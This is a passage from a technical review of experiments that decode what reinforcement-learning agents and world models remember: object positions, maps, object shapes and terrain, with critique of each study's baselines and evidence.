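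Guo and colleagues trained each network only twice, with a different random seed each time. For the terrain, the spread they report is sometimes larger than the loss itself (0.131 ± 0.185 for CPC), so the ranking of methods there means little. For objects in the symmetrical room and the maze, the spread of the losses is at most 0.015.

### Objects that teleport the agent

Guo and colleagues suspected that the objects changed the agent's view too little. A contrastive network could distinguish real views from random ones without using the objects, and predicting the next frame didn't require a network to remember an object that had left the view.

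The test used two small square rooms that looked alike. The agent started in a notch in one wall, and two visually different objects appeared at random positions in each episode. In one room the objects did nothing, while in the other, touching an object sent the agent straight back to the notch. The decoder's losses for the object positions were as follows.

| Training method | Harmless objects | Teleporting objects | Reduction |
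|---|---|---|---|
| Next frame | 0.148 | 0.108 | 27% |
| CPC, 30 steps | 0.168 | 0.137 | 18% |
| CPC\|Action, 30 steps | 0.164 | 0.086 | 48% |

Recordings of individual episodes show where the difference came from. The decoder could locate a harmless object while it was in view, but the object faded from the reconstruction as soon as the agent turned away. A teleporting object stayed in the reconstruction after the agent turned away and moved elsewhere. When the agent had seen only one of the two teleporting objects, the decoder had already narrowed down the other's location by ruling out places the agent had seen were empty.

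CPC|Action probably gained most because it receives the agent's future actions. If the network receives five forward steps as input, it can predict the jump back to the notch only if the belief records an object in the agent's way.

The decoder gave a separate probability for each of 36 cells, two of which contained objects. If the loss is an average over cells, in natural logarithms, a decoder that gave every cell a probability of 2/36 would have a loss of about 0.215. On that assumption, the loss with the CPC|Action belief was about a quarter below this rough baseline for harmless objects and 60 percent below it for teleporting ones. The reduction for harmless objects could come entirely from objects in view.

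The losses alone don't prove better memory, however. When the agent is teleported, it can infer that it has just walked into an object. It also returns to the notch, where it may have a better view of the room. The exact belief about the objects could therefore be more certain in the teleporting room, and this could account for part of the improvement. The episodes in which the agent looks away are better evidence, but they are only examples, and Guo and colleagues don't report the loss separately for objects out of view. They also don't say how many seeds this comparison used, although the reported spreads (at most 0.020) are smaller than the differences.

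The usual lesson is that a belief trained on prediction keeps what helps to predict future observations. Remembering a harmless object does help, because the agent will see it again when it turns round, but it improves the prediction only for those views and only for the few pixels that the object fills. A teleport replaces the whole view and changes everything the agent sees afterwards. The two rooms therefore differ only in degree, and the agent might remember the same harmless object under a training method that gives it more weight.

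### When the reconstruction should be spread out

Guo and colleagues also built an environment with two parallel hallways that look the same from inside, and started the agent in one of them at random. The agent cannot tell which hallway it is in from what it has seen until it gets near the exit. The decoder divided its probability between the two hallways, then settled on one as soon as the agent could look out. All three training methods produced this behaviour.

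The same thing happens over a longer period in a simple grid world, where the agent sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it. At first it sees only empty floor, and the decoder can rule out only positions that the agent's moves make impossible. For example, an agent that has taken six steps forward without hitting a wall can't have started three cells from the wall ahead. At step 32 the top wall comes into view, and the reconstruction immediately narrows to three neighbouring possibilities. It takes another 20 steps to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

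The nearly symmetrical room, which measures 9 by 10 units, is a less clear case. Only faint pulses of light moving along the walls distinguish one end from the other. The decoder often divided its probability between the agent's true position and the matching position on the other side. An even split between two positions gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss for CPC|Action was 0.689, but other errors contribute to this figure and the match may be a coincidence.

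Here the spread correctly describes the learned belief, but the exact belief would have been narrower. The lights carry information about which end is which. The decoder also received the agent's starting position and orientation, so a complete record of the agent's movements should have been enough to locate it. In the hallways, the decoder was not given the starting position, and no memory could have done better.

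### Decoding loss as a measure of discovery

An agent that moves at random finds objects only by chance. In *World Discovery Models*, Azar and colleagues trained agents to look for information and measured how well they did by the decoder's log loss, which they call the discovery loss. This loss depends on where the agent chooses to go, so an object can be missing from the reconstruction because the agent forgot it or never found it.

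The agent itself never receives this loss, which requires the true state. Its reward is the amount by which the latest observation improves the forecast of a later one:

reward = ln [p(later observation | history including the latest observation) / p(later observation | history without it)].

Both forecasts take account of the actions in between. If the latest observation raises the probability of what the agent later sees from 1/4 to 1/2, the reward is ln 2. If an object jumps to a random place in its room at every step, the agent will always predict its position badly, so an agent rewarded for prediction error would keep watching it. With this reward, the expected value is zero, because seeing where the object is now does not help predict where it will be next.

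Azar and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional world with a central room and four rooms around it. The agent sees 5 by 5 cells, and an episode lasts 400 steps. In the first experiment, one room held an object that stayed still during each episode but changed position between episodes, and another held an object that jumped around at random. On average, the agent that looked four steps ahead had the stationary object in view for 300 steps and the jumping one for 1.4, while an agent rewarded for prediction error had the stationary object in view for 0.1 steps and the jumping one for 158. The four-step agent's discovery loss for the stationary object was less than a tenth of the best rival method's.

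This shows successful exploration more than successful memory, since a decoder needs little memory to locate an object that is in view three quarters of the time. A better test of memory had two objects bouncing between the walls of separate rooms, so the agent could not watch both. After the agent left one object to find the other, the decoder still tracked the unseen object with a small error, so the belief must have been updating the object's position according to how it moved.

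Forecast length again made a large difference. When one room held an object that wandered at random, one cell at a time, agents looking one or two steps ahead spent over 350 of the 400 steps watching it. The object's next position could be predicted well from its current one, but its position several steps later could be predicted less well, and the agent that looked four steps ahead ignored it and found the stationary object. Looking further ahead was not always better. In a maze of connected rooms, only the agents looking one and two steps ahead reached the last room, in 68 and 82 percent of episodes respectively, while the agent looking ten steps ahead never reached it.

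The discovery loss has to be interpreted separately for each object. A jumping object that is out of view could be in any of 48 cells, so even the exact belief about it has a loss of ln 48, or 3.87. A single total would combine this unavoidable loss with loss the agent could have reduced by learning.

The stationary objects were harmless, yet the agent still knew where several of them were after it had moved on through the maze. This is compatible with the teleport experiment because the maze observations were much simpler. Each object had its own input layer, separate from the walls, instead of being a few pixels in a detailed scene, so an error about an object made up a larger part of the prediction error.

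### Is predictive value enough?

Later experiments support the idea that training on prediction can store information well before it is needed. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* studies a transformer trained on a process that produces two random bits and then a third that depends on both. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Distances between the transformer's internal representations closely matched distances between exact beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched differences in the next prediction much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that would matter only later. These distinctions were visible in the combined activity of all layers, but not in the final layer alone.

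A harmless object can also stay in memory with the right training target. *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a test in a small 3D room with a single red cube and an agent moving at random. The network predicted compressed versions of future views instead of the views themselves. In one version, the compression was learned along with the belief, and in the other it was a fixed random function. Both beliefs contained the cube's position shortly after the agent saw it, but the network with the learned compression remembered it much better long after the agent looked away. The room and the cube were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the prediction targets.

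Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, supplied the baselines that were missing in 2018. They trained world models on recordings from mazes with coloured objects in new positions each time, then decoded the objects' positions relative to the agent. In the small maze, always guessing the average position gave a squared error of 23.9, and decoding from the current view alone gave 17.2. Decoding from the best world model gave 6.2, and a similar network trained directly on the object positions reached 0.3. In the large maze, which had six objects instead of three, the errors were 64.8, 56.2, 33.8 and 9.2, in the same order. By learning to predict, the best world model had therefore stored a good deal about objects out of view, but much less than a network could hold.

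These world models had to predict whole images, and Pasukonis and colleagues suspect that training the models to remember everything shortens their memory. In the largest maze, an agent trained only on reward reached 17.7 targets per episode, while the best agent with a world model reached 5.6. The researchers speculate that reward-based training leads an agent to discard whatever the task does not need. However, the two agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

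Training on reward does not cleanly separate relevant from irrelevant information either. When Lambrechts and colleagues added four irrelevant variables to their T-shaped maze, the network still held more bits about them than about the treasure and the agent's position, because there was more to record about them. A training method can also drop information that matters. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* that two popular objectives can yield representations that are insufficient for choosing the best actions.

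People show a related pattern, in which an object's use in making a prediction mattered more for memory than its effect on the result. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, asked participants to predict which of five buckets a ball would fall into after passing through a set of obstacles, then tested their memory of the obstacles. The ball would hit some obstacles without this changing which bucket it fell into. Other obstacles could change the bucket, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. Participants remembered the first kind better. A model in which people store whatever their mental simulation runs into correlated with these memories at 0.84, while a model in which they store what is valuable for the final answer correlated at −0.65.

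Some designers now train world models directly to recall the observations that help prediction. *Learning What to Recall* (2026) describes a video world model that keeps past observations in a separate store. During training, the system scores each stored observation by how much it helps predict what actually happens next, and uses the scores to teach a second network which observations to retrieve when the future is unknown.

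A network can still fail to remember an object that would help its predictions if it cannot represent how the object moves. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) tested FloWM, a world model trained to predict camera images, in a 3D room with six sliding blocks. FloWM keeps five copies of a map of the floor. One stays still, and each of the others shifts by one cell per step in one of the four main directions. The model watched the room for 70 steps, then received only the agent's actions for another 70. A large decoder then found the exact cell of 89 percent of the blocks that were out of view, even though the blocks only slid and bounced. A linear decoder that read the map one cell at a time found 66 percent, so the larger decoder worked out some of the positions by combining information from several cells or in more complicated ways.

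When the blocks moved diagonally, the large decoder found 4 percent of those out of view. Remembering these blocks would have helped prediction just as much. FloWM's image error was 23 times higher than before on test videos that included diagonal and faster movement. Further training on such videos reduced the error, but a decoder trained on them still found only 11 percent of the diagonally moving blocks. A conventional tracking program, which received the blocks' approximate positions from the simulator whenever they were visible, found 93 percent. The history contained enough information to follow the blocks, but FloWM's map had no copy that moved diagonally.

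## Maps and shapes decoded from agents that never see them whole

In the earlier experiments, the agent could see each ghost, cube or sliding block whole, so it mainly had to remember where they were. Someone walking through a city never sees the whole street plan, and a hand feels a block only one contact at a time. An agent can only piece together a map or shape like these from many partial observations. Three experiments tested whether agents do this without being trained on the complete map or shape.

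### A city map from street-level frames

Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, simulated a city by placing coloured boxes at random on a flat plane, rearranging them every episode. A fixed program moved the camera between random places. A recurrent network received the street-level frames and the actions, and learned to predict later frames. The researchers then trained a separate decoder to draw the city from above using the network's belief state, without letting the decoder's errors change that belief.

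Each new building appeared on the decoded map when it came into view and stayed there after the camera turned away. Late in an episode, the network could predict what the camera would show as it turned.

In theory, a network could learn all this by predicting only the next frame. Leaving out the actions, the probability of a whole sequence of future frames x₁, x₂, x₃ is a product of one-step forecasts:

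p(x₁, x₂, x₃ | b) = p(x₁ | b) · p(x₂ | b, x₁) · p(x₃ | b, x₁, x₂).

If the network gets every factor exactly right, its belief b must contain whatever the past implies about the distant future. But consecutive frames are so alike that the last few nearly determine the next one. Remembering a building from much earlier hardly improves the forecast, so training does little to make the network store it.

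Gregor and colleagues therefore made the network predict further ahead, a technique called overshooting. A second recurrent network starts from the belief and runs forward using only the actions. Its state after several steps is used to predict the frame at that step. The longest forecasts in the city were 12 steps.

A simple count shows why this helps. Suppose a building seen earlier comes back into view at frame 101 and stays for 12 frames. A network that predicts one frame ahead needs its memory of the building only for frame 101, because each later frame resembles the one before. Over the 12 starting points from frame 89 to frame 100, that is 1 forecast in 12. A network that predicts all of the next 12 frames from each of these starting points makes 144 forecasts, and 78 of them include the building. For those 78, the network has no recent frame to copy from. (To save computation, the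 actual training used a random selection of forecasts.)

The researchers compared a generative model that learns a probability distribution over frames, a deterministic model that outputs a single frame, and the contrastive method that Guo and colleagues had used. Longer forecasts improved the decoded positions and maps for all three, up to a point. The generative model produced the best maps and improved the most with longer forecasts, probably because a distant frame has many possible versions.

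Contrastive training gave the most accurate positions at every forecast length but poor maps. Gregor and colleagues suggest that the network must encode the agent's exact position to distinguish the real frame from others in the same walk. A few conspicuous features may be enough to distinguish the real frame from frames of other cities, since the cities look so different.

In the published examples, the squared map error is about 160 for contrastive training with one-step forecasts and about 117 for the generative model with 12-step forecasts and an added memory. The second error is 27 percent lower, but this difference does not isolate the effect of training method, forecast length or memory, because all three changed. The researchers also did not report a belief-blind baseline. A decoder without the belief could still draw the plane and a typical density of buildings, so it is hard to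 say how much of the city the belief captures at an error of 117.

### Information that is present but hard to read

Gregor and colleagues compared a plain LSTM with two networks that also had an external memory. One memory saved a new vector at every step and erased nothing. It had room for 1,350 vectors of 200 numbers, or 270,000 numbers in all. The other, a Kanerva memory, revised its existing contents with each new input and had room for only 32 vectors of 512 numbers, about a sixteenth as much. Despite its smaller size, the Kanerva memory gave significantly better maps than either the larger memory or the plain LSTM.

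The larger store very likely contained the information, since it kept a vector from every step. But the decoder received only some of these vectors, retrieved using the current belief as the query. To draw a map, the decoder would need vectors from every part of the walk and would have to convert views from many positions and directions into one plan. The Kanerva memory combined each new input with what it already held, so it may have done some of this work before decoding.

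Whether the belief contains the map therefore depends on whether the belief includes the whole store or only the retrieved vectors. If it includes the whole store, the information was there and the decoder failed to extract it; otherwise, the belief had lost the information. Gregor and colleagues point out that a recording of everything an agent has observed contains all the information any model could have. They suggest that researchers want a compact representation that is easy to access. This is close to Hewitt and colleagues' notion of usable information, although a map that is hard for the researcher's decoder to extract might still be easy for the agent's own decision-making network to extract.

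Maps were harder to decode when the researchers trained the belief together with an agent that learned from reward, but the reason is again ambiguous. Learning from reward might have removed map information from the belief, or it might have kept changing how the belief encoded that information, so that the decoder was always learning an outdated code. Freezing the agent before training the decoder, as Moreno and colleagues did, would rule out the second explanation.

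In these reward-based tasks, longer forecasts improved the maps but not the reward. The researchers note that permanent landmarks on the horizon may have let the agent find its goal without a map. In a larger natural landscape, an agent collecting blocks had an approximate map in its belief, but the parts it had not seen for a while faded.

### The shape of a block from the sensors of a hand

*Learning Awareness Models* (Amos, Dinh and colleagues, 2018) used a simulated robot hand with no camera. Its 132 sensor readings covered only the hand: the positions and speeds of its joints, the state of its 13 motors, the accelerations of its fingertips and the pressure at 19 points on its surface. In each episode, a box, a cylinder or an ellipsoid of random size and orientation lay under the hand. A script closed the hand around the object and released it three times.

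Amos and colleagues trained a world model to predict the sensor readings. It had a "predictor", which updated the belief after an action, and a "corrector", which revised it after an observation. These correspond to the sum over T and the factor Z in the exact update. They trained the model to forecast up to 30 steps ahead from every moment in an episode, using the predictor alone. After freezing the model, they trained decoders, which they called diagnostic models, to identify the object's shape from the belief.

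Naming the shape is easy while the fingers are closed around the object. The real test comes after the hand lets go, although even then the joints of an opening hand still carry some trace of what it held. The researchers therefore compared the decoder with three others:

- a network that saw only the current sensor readings, to measure what the hand's posture gives away
- a recurrent network trained directly on the shape labels, to estimate the best achievable result
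- a recurrent network with random, untrained recurrent weights, to measure what any network with a memory would retain.

Over 5,000 test episodes, the world model reliably preserved the shape while the hand was open. Amos and colleagues compared it with the random network and concluded that arbitrary memory was not enough to explain this. They published the losses as curves. For scale, a decoder that ignores the belief has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, if the three shapes are equally common.

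Remembering the shape helps the model predict the next grasp, because the same block will stop the fingers again. Like the teleporting objects in the 3D rooms, the block changes many of the agent's later observations at once. It is also easier to remember than a ghost, because its shape stays the same throughout the episode. This result therefore does not show that the model can track an object that changes while the hand is not touching it.

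Amos and colleagues then let the hand collect its own data. It used rollouts to choose actions that would maximize the uncertainty of its sensor predictions over the next 100 steps, carried them out and learned from the results. Apart from the unknown object, everything in the simulation was deterministic, so uncertainty came either from a poor model or from not yet having felt enough of the object. The hand began to play with the object, and a model trained on these data preserved the shape better between contacts than one trained on the scripted grasps.

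The researchers also gave the hand other goals. When the goal was to maximise fingertip pressure, the hand usually squeezed the block, but it often made a fist and pressed its fingers into its own palm instead. High pressure alone therefore doesn't prove that the model represents the block. When the goal was to make sensor readings as predictable as possible, the hand pulled away from the object. This is better evidence that the rollouts included contact with something below, but every episode had an object there, so pulling away did not require identifying which one.

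The last test used a real Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has 24 joints. Changing the size of a real object for every trial would have been too laborious, so the researchers fixed a soft foam wedge to a turntable and decoded its orientation instead. Over two days they recorded 1,140 sequences of two grasps each. They held out the 47 sequences from the first session for testing and trained on the other 1,093. The decoder could recover the wedge's orientation from the model's belief.

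The hand sometimes turned the wedge by 10 to 20 degrees without the researchers' ground-truth records showing it, so some of the decoder's apparent errors may have been correct. The real hand held only one object, so this part of the study shows that the method works with real sensors but does not test whether the model can tell real shapes apart.

### Maps in the memory of a blind agent

The city camera and the robot hand followed a script while their networks learned to predict. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) instead trained agents on reward alone. The agents had to reach a given point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start, in digital copies of real houses. They had no sight, hearing or touch, and received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start. At each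 step, an agent could move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees or stop.

In houses they had never been in, the blind agents reached the goal in 95.1 percent of episodes. They did less well on SPL, the usual measure of path efficiency, which scores each successful episode as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, and each failure as zero. They averaged 62.9 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for an agent with a depth camera. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46 percent, even when the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

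The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when they tried to move forward and their position changed less than expected. A linear probe detected collisions with 98 percent accuracy from the 3,072 numbers in the learned belief, and with 96 percent accuracy from just ten of them. Random guessing would give 50 percent, although the belief-blind baseline could be higher. With no memory, the agents almost never reached the goal, and their performance kept improving until their memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which they travelled 89 metres on average.

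Wijmans and colleagues tested whether an agent's belief at the end of an episode contained a map. They trained a decoder to mark the free and blocked floor within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, using only that belief. They compared it with a decoder for an untrained network that had received the observations from the same path. They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true regions share divided by the area they cover together. IoU averaged 32.5 percent for the trained agents and 12.5 percent for the untrained network. If the predicted and true regions are the same size, an IoU of 32.5 percent means that about half of each overlaps the other.

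Both networks received the same path, so the difference comes from training and doesn't show how much of the layout the agent knew. The researchers trained the decoder with errors on blocked cells weighted three times as heavily as errors on free cells, so an uncertain decoder would tend to mark a cell as blocked and might get a low IoU for that reason.

The decoder also supplied some of the map. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that drawing the second wall requires knowledge of how houses are built as well as the agent's memory. A decoder trained to draw the map from the agent's path would have been a useful extra baseline, because the agent can only walk on free floor, so its path already reveals part of the map.

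### A second agent that reuses the memory

Wijmans and colleagues then tested the memory without a decoder. When the first agent reached its goal, they copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which started from the same place with the same goal. They had trained the second agent to navigate with such memories, without changing the first agent. If the memory was useful, the second agent should find a shorter path than the first.

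The second agent's SPL was 85.0 percent, compared with 62.9 for the first. Part of that 22-point difference arose because the second agent ran only in episodes that the first had completed. Leaving out the failures would raise the first agent's average to about 66. The better comparison is with second agents that began with an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network. The first agent's memory improved SPL by 13 points and the success rate by 4 points over both.

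The memory was just as useful for the trip back from the goal to the start, so it was not simply a list of moves to repeat. The second agent also crossed floor that the first had never stepped on. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first path, or 0.55 metres on the return trip. These distances are only one or two steps, which suggests that many of the shortcuts cut corners and relatively few led through unexplored rooms.

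Most of the saving seems to have come from leaving out detours. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62 percent had at least one excursion, a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop. The average excursion took 101 steps. The second agent left out far more excursions with the first agent's memory than with either control memory.

Wijmans and colleagues concluded that the first agent forgets its excursions. They trained more decoders to recover its past positions. For positions 100 steps earlier, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when the decoder received the memory from a different episode. The decoder made systematic errors on excursions and was less confident that the agent had been there.

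The evidence for forgetting is weaker than the evidence for a useful memory. The second agent would avoid a dead end whether the memory recorded it as a dead end or contained no trace of it. The researchers also divided each position error by the distance between the past position and the current one, so an error of 1 metre counts as 0.2 if the agent is now 5 metres away, but as 0.5 if it is 2 metres away. An agent returning from a loop is often close to where it was, so the same error probably counts for more. Some of the apparent forgetting could also be information that was present but hard to decode.

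### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map decoding with an agent that had a depth camera and got contradictory results. One might expect a camera to improve the map in the agent's memory, because it gives the agent more information about its surroundings.

| Agent and score | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, IoU | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| With depth camera, IoU | 40.1% | 42.9% |
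| With depth camera, class-balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

Class-balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on free cells and the accuracy on blocked cells. It can disagree with IoU because uninformed guesses score differently on the two measures. If 40 percent of the cells are free, a decoder that marks every cell as free gets an IoU of 40 percent on free floor and a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. The balanced score therefore gives some reason to think that the trained agent's memory contained part of the layout. The two agents' IoU scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested them in different sets of houses.

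Wijmans and colleagues suspect that an agent builds a map only when the task has no easier solution. An agent that can see the next doorway has less need to remember it. It might keep only a rough outline of how rooms connect, which this decoder was not designed to find.

Other experiments did find spatial information in agents with cameras. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, decoded which nearby locations the agent could reach, and found that switching off certain individual neurons greatly changed its behaviour. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied 262 episodes with a real robot and found that the robot's memory held information about the scene's structure and the area explored. It also held fairly precise plans, but only for a short distance ahead.

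In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) likewise disturbed the memory of an agent trained on reward in simulated mazes. The agent navigated much worse when they altered the parts of its activity that were most informative about its behaviour.

### The ground under a walking robot

The most practical use of such decoding is in robots that walk over ground they cannot see properly. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, that combines a height map from depth sensors with what the robot senses through its legs. The height map is often wrong, for example when the sensors register tall grass as solid ground or miss a transparent surface, so the controller has to estimate the real terrain in its recurrent belief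 state.

Miki and colleagues decoded this belief into a profile of the terrain and watched how it changed in several tests.

- A block of soft foam looked solid to the sensors. The decoded ground was at first as high as the block, then dropped when the robot's foot sank in. It stayed low after the foot had left the foam.
- The sensors could not properly see a step made of clear acrylic. The decoded ground was flat until the robot hit the step, then rose.
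- When the researchers covered the sensors, the robot bumped into the first stair, after which the decoded ground changed and the robot climbed the stairs.
- On a slippery platform, the decoded friction fell and the robot began to take faster steps.

These cases show a belief combining two sources of evidence and retaining the result, but they don't show that the robot discovered terrain by itself. During training in simulation, the belief had to reproduce the true terrain heights and 50 other quantities that the real robot cannot measure, including friction and contact forces. The researchers reused the decoder from this training. One of the MiniPacman agents was also supervised with the true state.

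When the sensors work well, the decoded terrain is weak evidence of memory, because the decoder can receive the current height readings through a gate in the network. The cases with foam or covered sensors are more informative because the current readings were wrong or missing.

Miki and colleagues write that the robot might still step off a cliff, because its sensors cannot detect what lies beyond the edge and the controller acts as if the ground continues. They propose estimating the uncertainty explicitly, so that the robot could probe doubtful ground with a foot.

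Later designs differ in whether the robot acts on the reconstruction. *Walking with Terrain Reconstruction* (2024) describes a four-legged robot whose controller takes as input a reconstructed height map that includes the ground beneath and behind the robot, so an error in the reconstruction can directly cause a bad step. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the reconstruction only in training. Their humanoid and four-legged robots have no terrain sensors. In simulation, a decoder had to use the belief to predict the true terrain, the robot's velocity and its noise-free sensor readings one step ahead. The researchers removed the decoder before the robots walked on real stairs.

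The decoded terrain followed the general slope of the stairs but smoothed out their edges, which is expected from a decoder trained on squared error when the exact position of an edge is uncertain. Pan and colleagues also tracked the estimate as a simulated humanoid walked into a staircase. When its foot hit the first step, the decoded slope was about 10 degrees, while the true slope was about 17. Less than half a second later, the estimate overshot to more than 28 degrees. It moved back towards the true value after the humanoid had a foot firmly on the first step, about a second after the collision.

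The researchers fitted linear probes to the last layer before the action output to test whether this information reached the robot's actions. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average. The probes recovered the true terrain heights with an R² of 0.54, and the heights reconstructed by the network's own decoder with an R² of 0.92. The second figure measures how well the layer preserves the network's estimate, not how accurate that estimate is. Some of the gap is unavoidable because a blind robot cannot detect stairs before touching them.

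Pan and colleagues also ran one-second rollouts in which the controller received predicted sensor readings instead of real ones. During steady climbing, the predicted robot kept climbing with alternating legs. Just after the first collision, it ended in an unstable pose. The researchers caution that this does not forecast a real fall, because the network was trained to predict only single steps.

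Pan and colleagues also retrained the controller without some of its reconstruction targets. Removing both the terrain and the robot's own state harmed performance more than removing either one. They suggest that predicting leg positions may teach the network about terrain indirectly, because the ground determines where the legs can go. The robot hand learned about blocks in the same way, from their effects on its fingers. Decoding terrain from the controller trained to reconstruct only the robot's own state would test this explanation, but they report only how well that controller learned to walk.

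## Agents allowed to look only part of the time

A decoded map or terrain profile shows what an agent's belief contains at one moment. A world model must also predict how the surroundings will change when the agent acts, and those predictions can be wrong even if the model starts with every object in the right place. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, exposed these predictions by training agents that received real observations only part of the time and had to act on their own model's output for the rest.

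At each step, the agent sees the real observation with probability p. Otherwise, it sees one that its world model has computed from the previous observation and the agent's last action. The previous observation may also have come from the model, so a run of missed frames is a rollout that lasts until the next real observation. If p is 10 percent, real observations are ten steps apart on average, and about one gap in eight is longer than 20 steps. The agent isn't told which observations are real.

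Freeman and colleagues trained the model together with the policy, the network that chooses the actions. They tried many slightly different sets of weights and moved towards those that earned more reward. They did not train the model to predict, so a wrong prediction affects training only if it leads to a worse action.

### A pole balanced at a slant

An agent can learn to act well from a model that is quite wrong. Freeman and colleagues illustrated this with the cart-pole, a pole hinged to a cart that the agent pushes left or right to keep the pole upright. Near the vertical, the pole's tilt θ grows with an acceleration of kθ, where k depends on gravity and the length of the pole. Suppose the agent's pushes add −aθ − bθ′, where θ′ is the speed at which the tilt is changing. The total acceleration is then

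θ″ = (k − a)θ − bθ′,

and the pole returns to the vertical whenever a > k and b > 0.

The model can be wrong, but only in a direction that still leads to the right actions. If k is really 10 but the model has k = 15, an agent trained in the model might settle on a = 20 and b = 5, which would also work in reality. If the model has k = 5, the agent might settle on a = 7, and the real pole would fall.

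The experiment used a harder version, in which the agent also had to swing the pole up. With p at 10 percent, the agent still swung the pole up and balanced it most of the time. At 5 percent, it succeeded about half the time.

To test what the models had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new agents entirely inside them, then moved those agents to the real cart-pole. In one model, trained at p = 5 percent, the new agent balanced the pole at a slant that would make a real pole fall. In the real environment, the same agent swung the pole up and balanced it for a while before it fell.

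Freeman and colleagues attribute the slant to a difference in difficulty between the two parts of the task. Balancing is easy once the pole is nearly upright, and an occasional real observation is enough to correct the agent, so an error in the model's balance point reduces the reward only slightly. Swinging the pole up without accurate predictions is much harder. The explanation is plausible, but they did not report the model's prediction error separately for swinging and balancing, which would have tested it directly.

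Agents developed a useful world model only when they needed one to solve the task. The models that worked best for training new agents came from agents that saw real frames with a probability p of about 3 to 5 percent. Agents that saw more real frames could solve the task without good predictions, so their models never learned the dynamics.

### Predictions compared action by action

A grid world showed more directly which dynamics a model had captured. The agent moves around a walled grid of 12 by 12 cells, collecting apples and avoiding fires. It sees the 5 by 5 cells around it, and its only memory is its latest observation, real or predicted.

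If the agent moves right, everything in view should shift one column to the left. The model can copy 20 of the 25 cells from the previous observation but has to predict the five in the new column. For 1,000 random moves in each direction, Freeman and colleagues correlated the model's output for each cell with what the agent would have seen. As with ghosts in MiniPacman, a model that never predicted an apple would have high accuracy but no correlation with the truth.

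For a typical model trained at p = 75 percent, the correlations were high only for moves down or right. Even for those moves, they were low in the newly visible row or column, as they should be. The model had no reliable prediction for moves up or left. A single score averaged over all moves would have hidden this difference and made the model look mediocre in every direction.

Freeman and colleagues say that the two directions were enough for the task. The agent saw the real grid three times out of four, so a bad prediction after a move up would usually have lasted only one step. The agent may also have learned to favour the moves it could predict, but they did not report how often it moved in each direction. Models trained with p near 50 percent, which the agents depended on more, were more likely to be accurate.

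Many of the models also failed to predict that an apple would disappear after the agent ate it, and this error had a different cause. The models were convolutional networks, which apply the same rule to every cell, so they could not treat the agent's cell differently. The reward encouraged learning about eaten apples, but the models' design prevented it, much as FloWM's map could not represent blocks that moved diagonally.

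### Predictions that nobody can read

Freeman and colleagues also tried a fully connected network, in which every input can affect every output. It had 10,650 adjustable weights, compared with 1,201 for the convolutional network, and could have represented the correct shifts more accurately if trained to do so. But they trained it on reward alone, and its predictions had no recognizable relation to the true next observation. Agents using it scored slightly but reliably lower than those with convolutional models.

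Freeman and colleagues compare this network to a recurrent one, whose internal vector can be useful even if people can't read it. The policy and the model learn together, so an output in the place reserved for an apple does not have to mean "apple". The model could signal food on the left with an odd combination of cells, and the policy could learn to respond to it. A cell-by-cell correlation would miss this because it tests for each piece of information only in its expected place.

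So the model may store something useful even when its reconstruction is unreadable, but the agents' scores do not prove that it does, because an agent that often sees the real grid could do fairly well while ignoring the model's output. Freeman and colleagues do not report replacing that output with a blank grid or the last real observation, which would have helped to show whether the agents use it.

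They ran a more informative test in their third environment, a car racing game. They froze the model and trained a new linear policy using only the values of the model's ten internal units. Some of these policies scored about 800 on average, enough to get round the track with occasional mistakes. Success was more common with models from agents that had seen fewer real frames, up to a point, and the average score was highest for models trained at p of about 40 percent. This test measures whether the internal values are useful for driving, without anyone having to interpret them.

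### A turn that was not on the track

In the racing game, a separate network first compressed each camera image into 16 numbers. The world model predicted how those numbers would change after an action, and the compression network's decoder turned the predictions back into pictures. The agent could still drive round the track with 70 percent of the real frames missing.

The published pictures come from a model trained with 90 percent of real frames missing. It predicted small movements of the car relative to the road, and sometimes an approaching bend. After many steps without a real frame, it predicted a turn that was not there, and the error lasted until the next real frame. The model also tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view. On a straight road, moving forward hardly changes the picture, so the policy had little use for predictions of it.

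The false turn is weaker evidence of bad dynamics than it appears. The game generates a new track each time, so after a long gap nobody could tell from the earlier frames whether the road ahead bends. The exact belief would be spread over several possible roads, but this model could output only one. The missing forward motion is a clearer fault, because forward motion follows from the car's speed.

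### Errors that affect decisions

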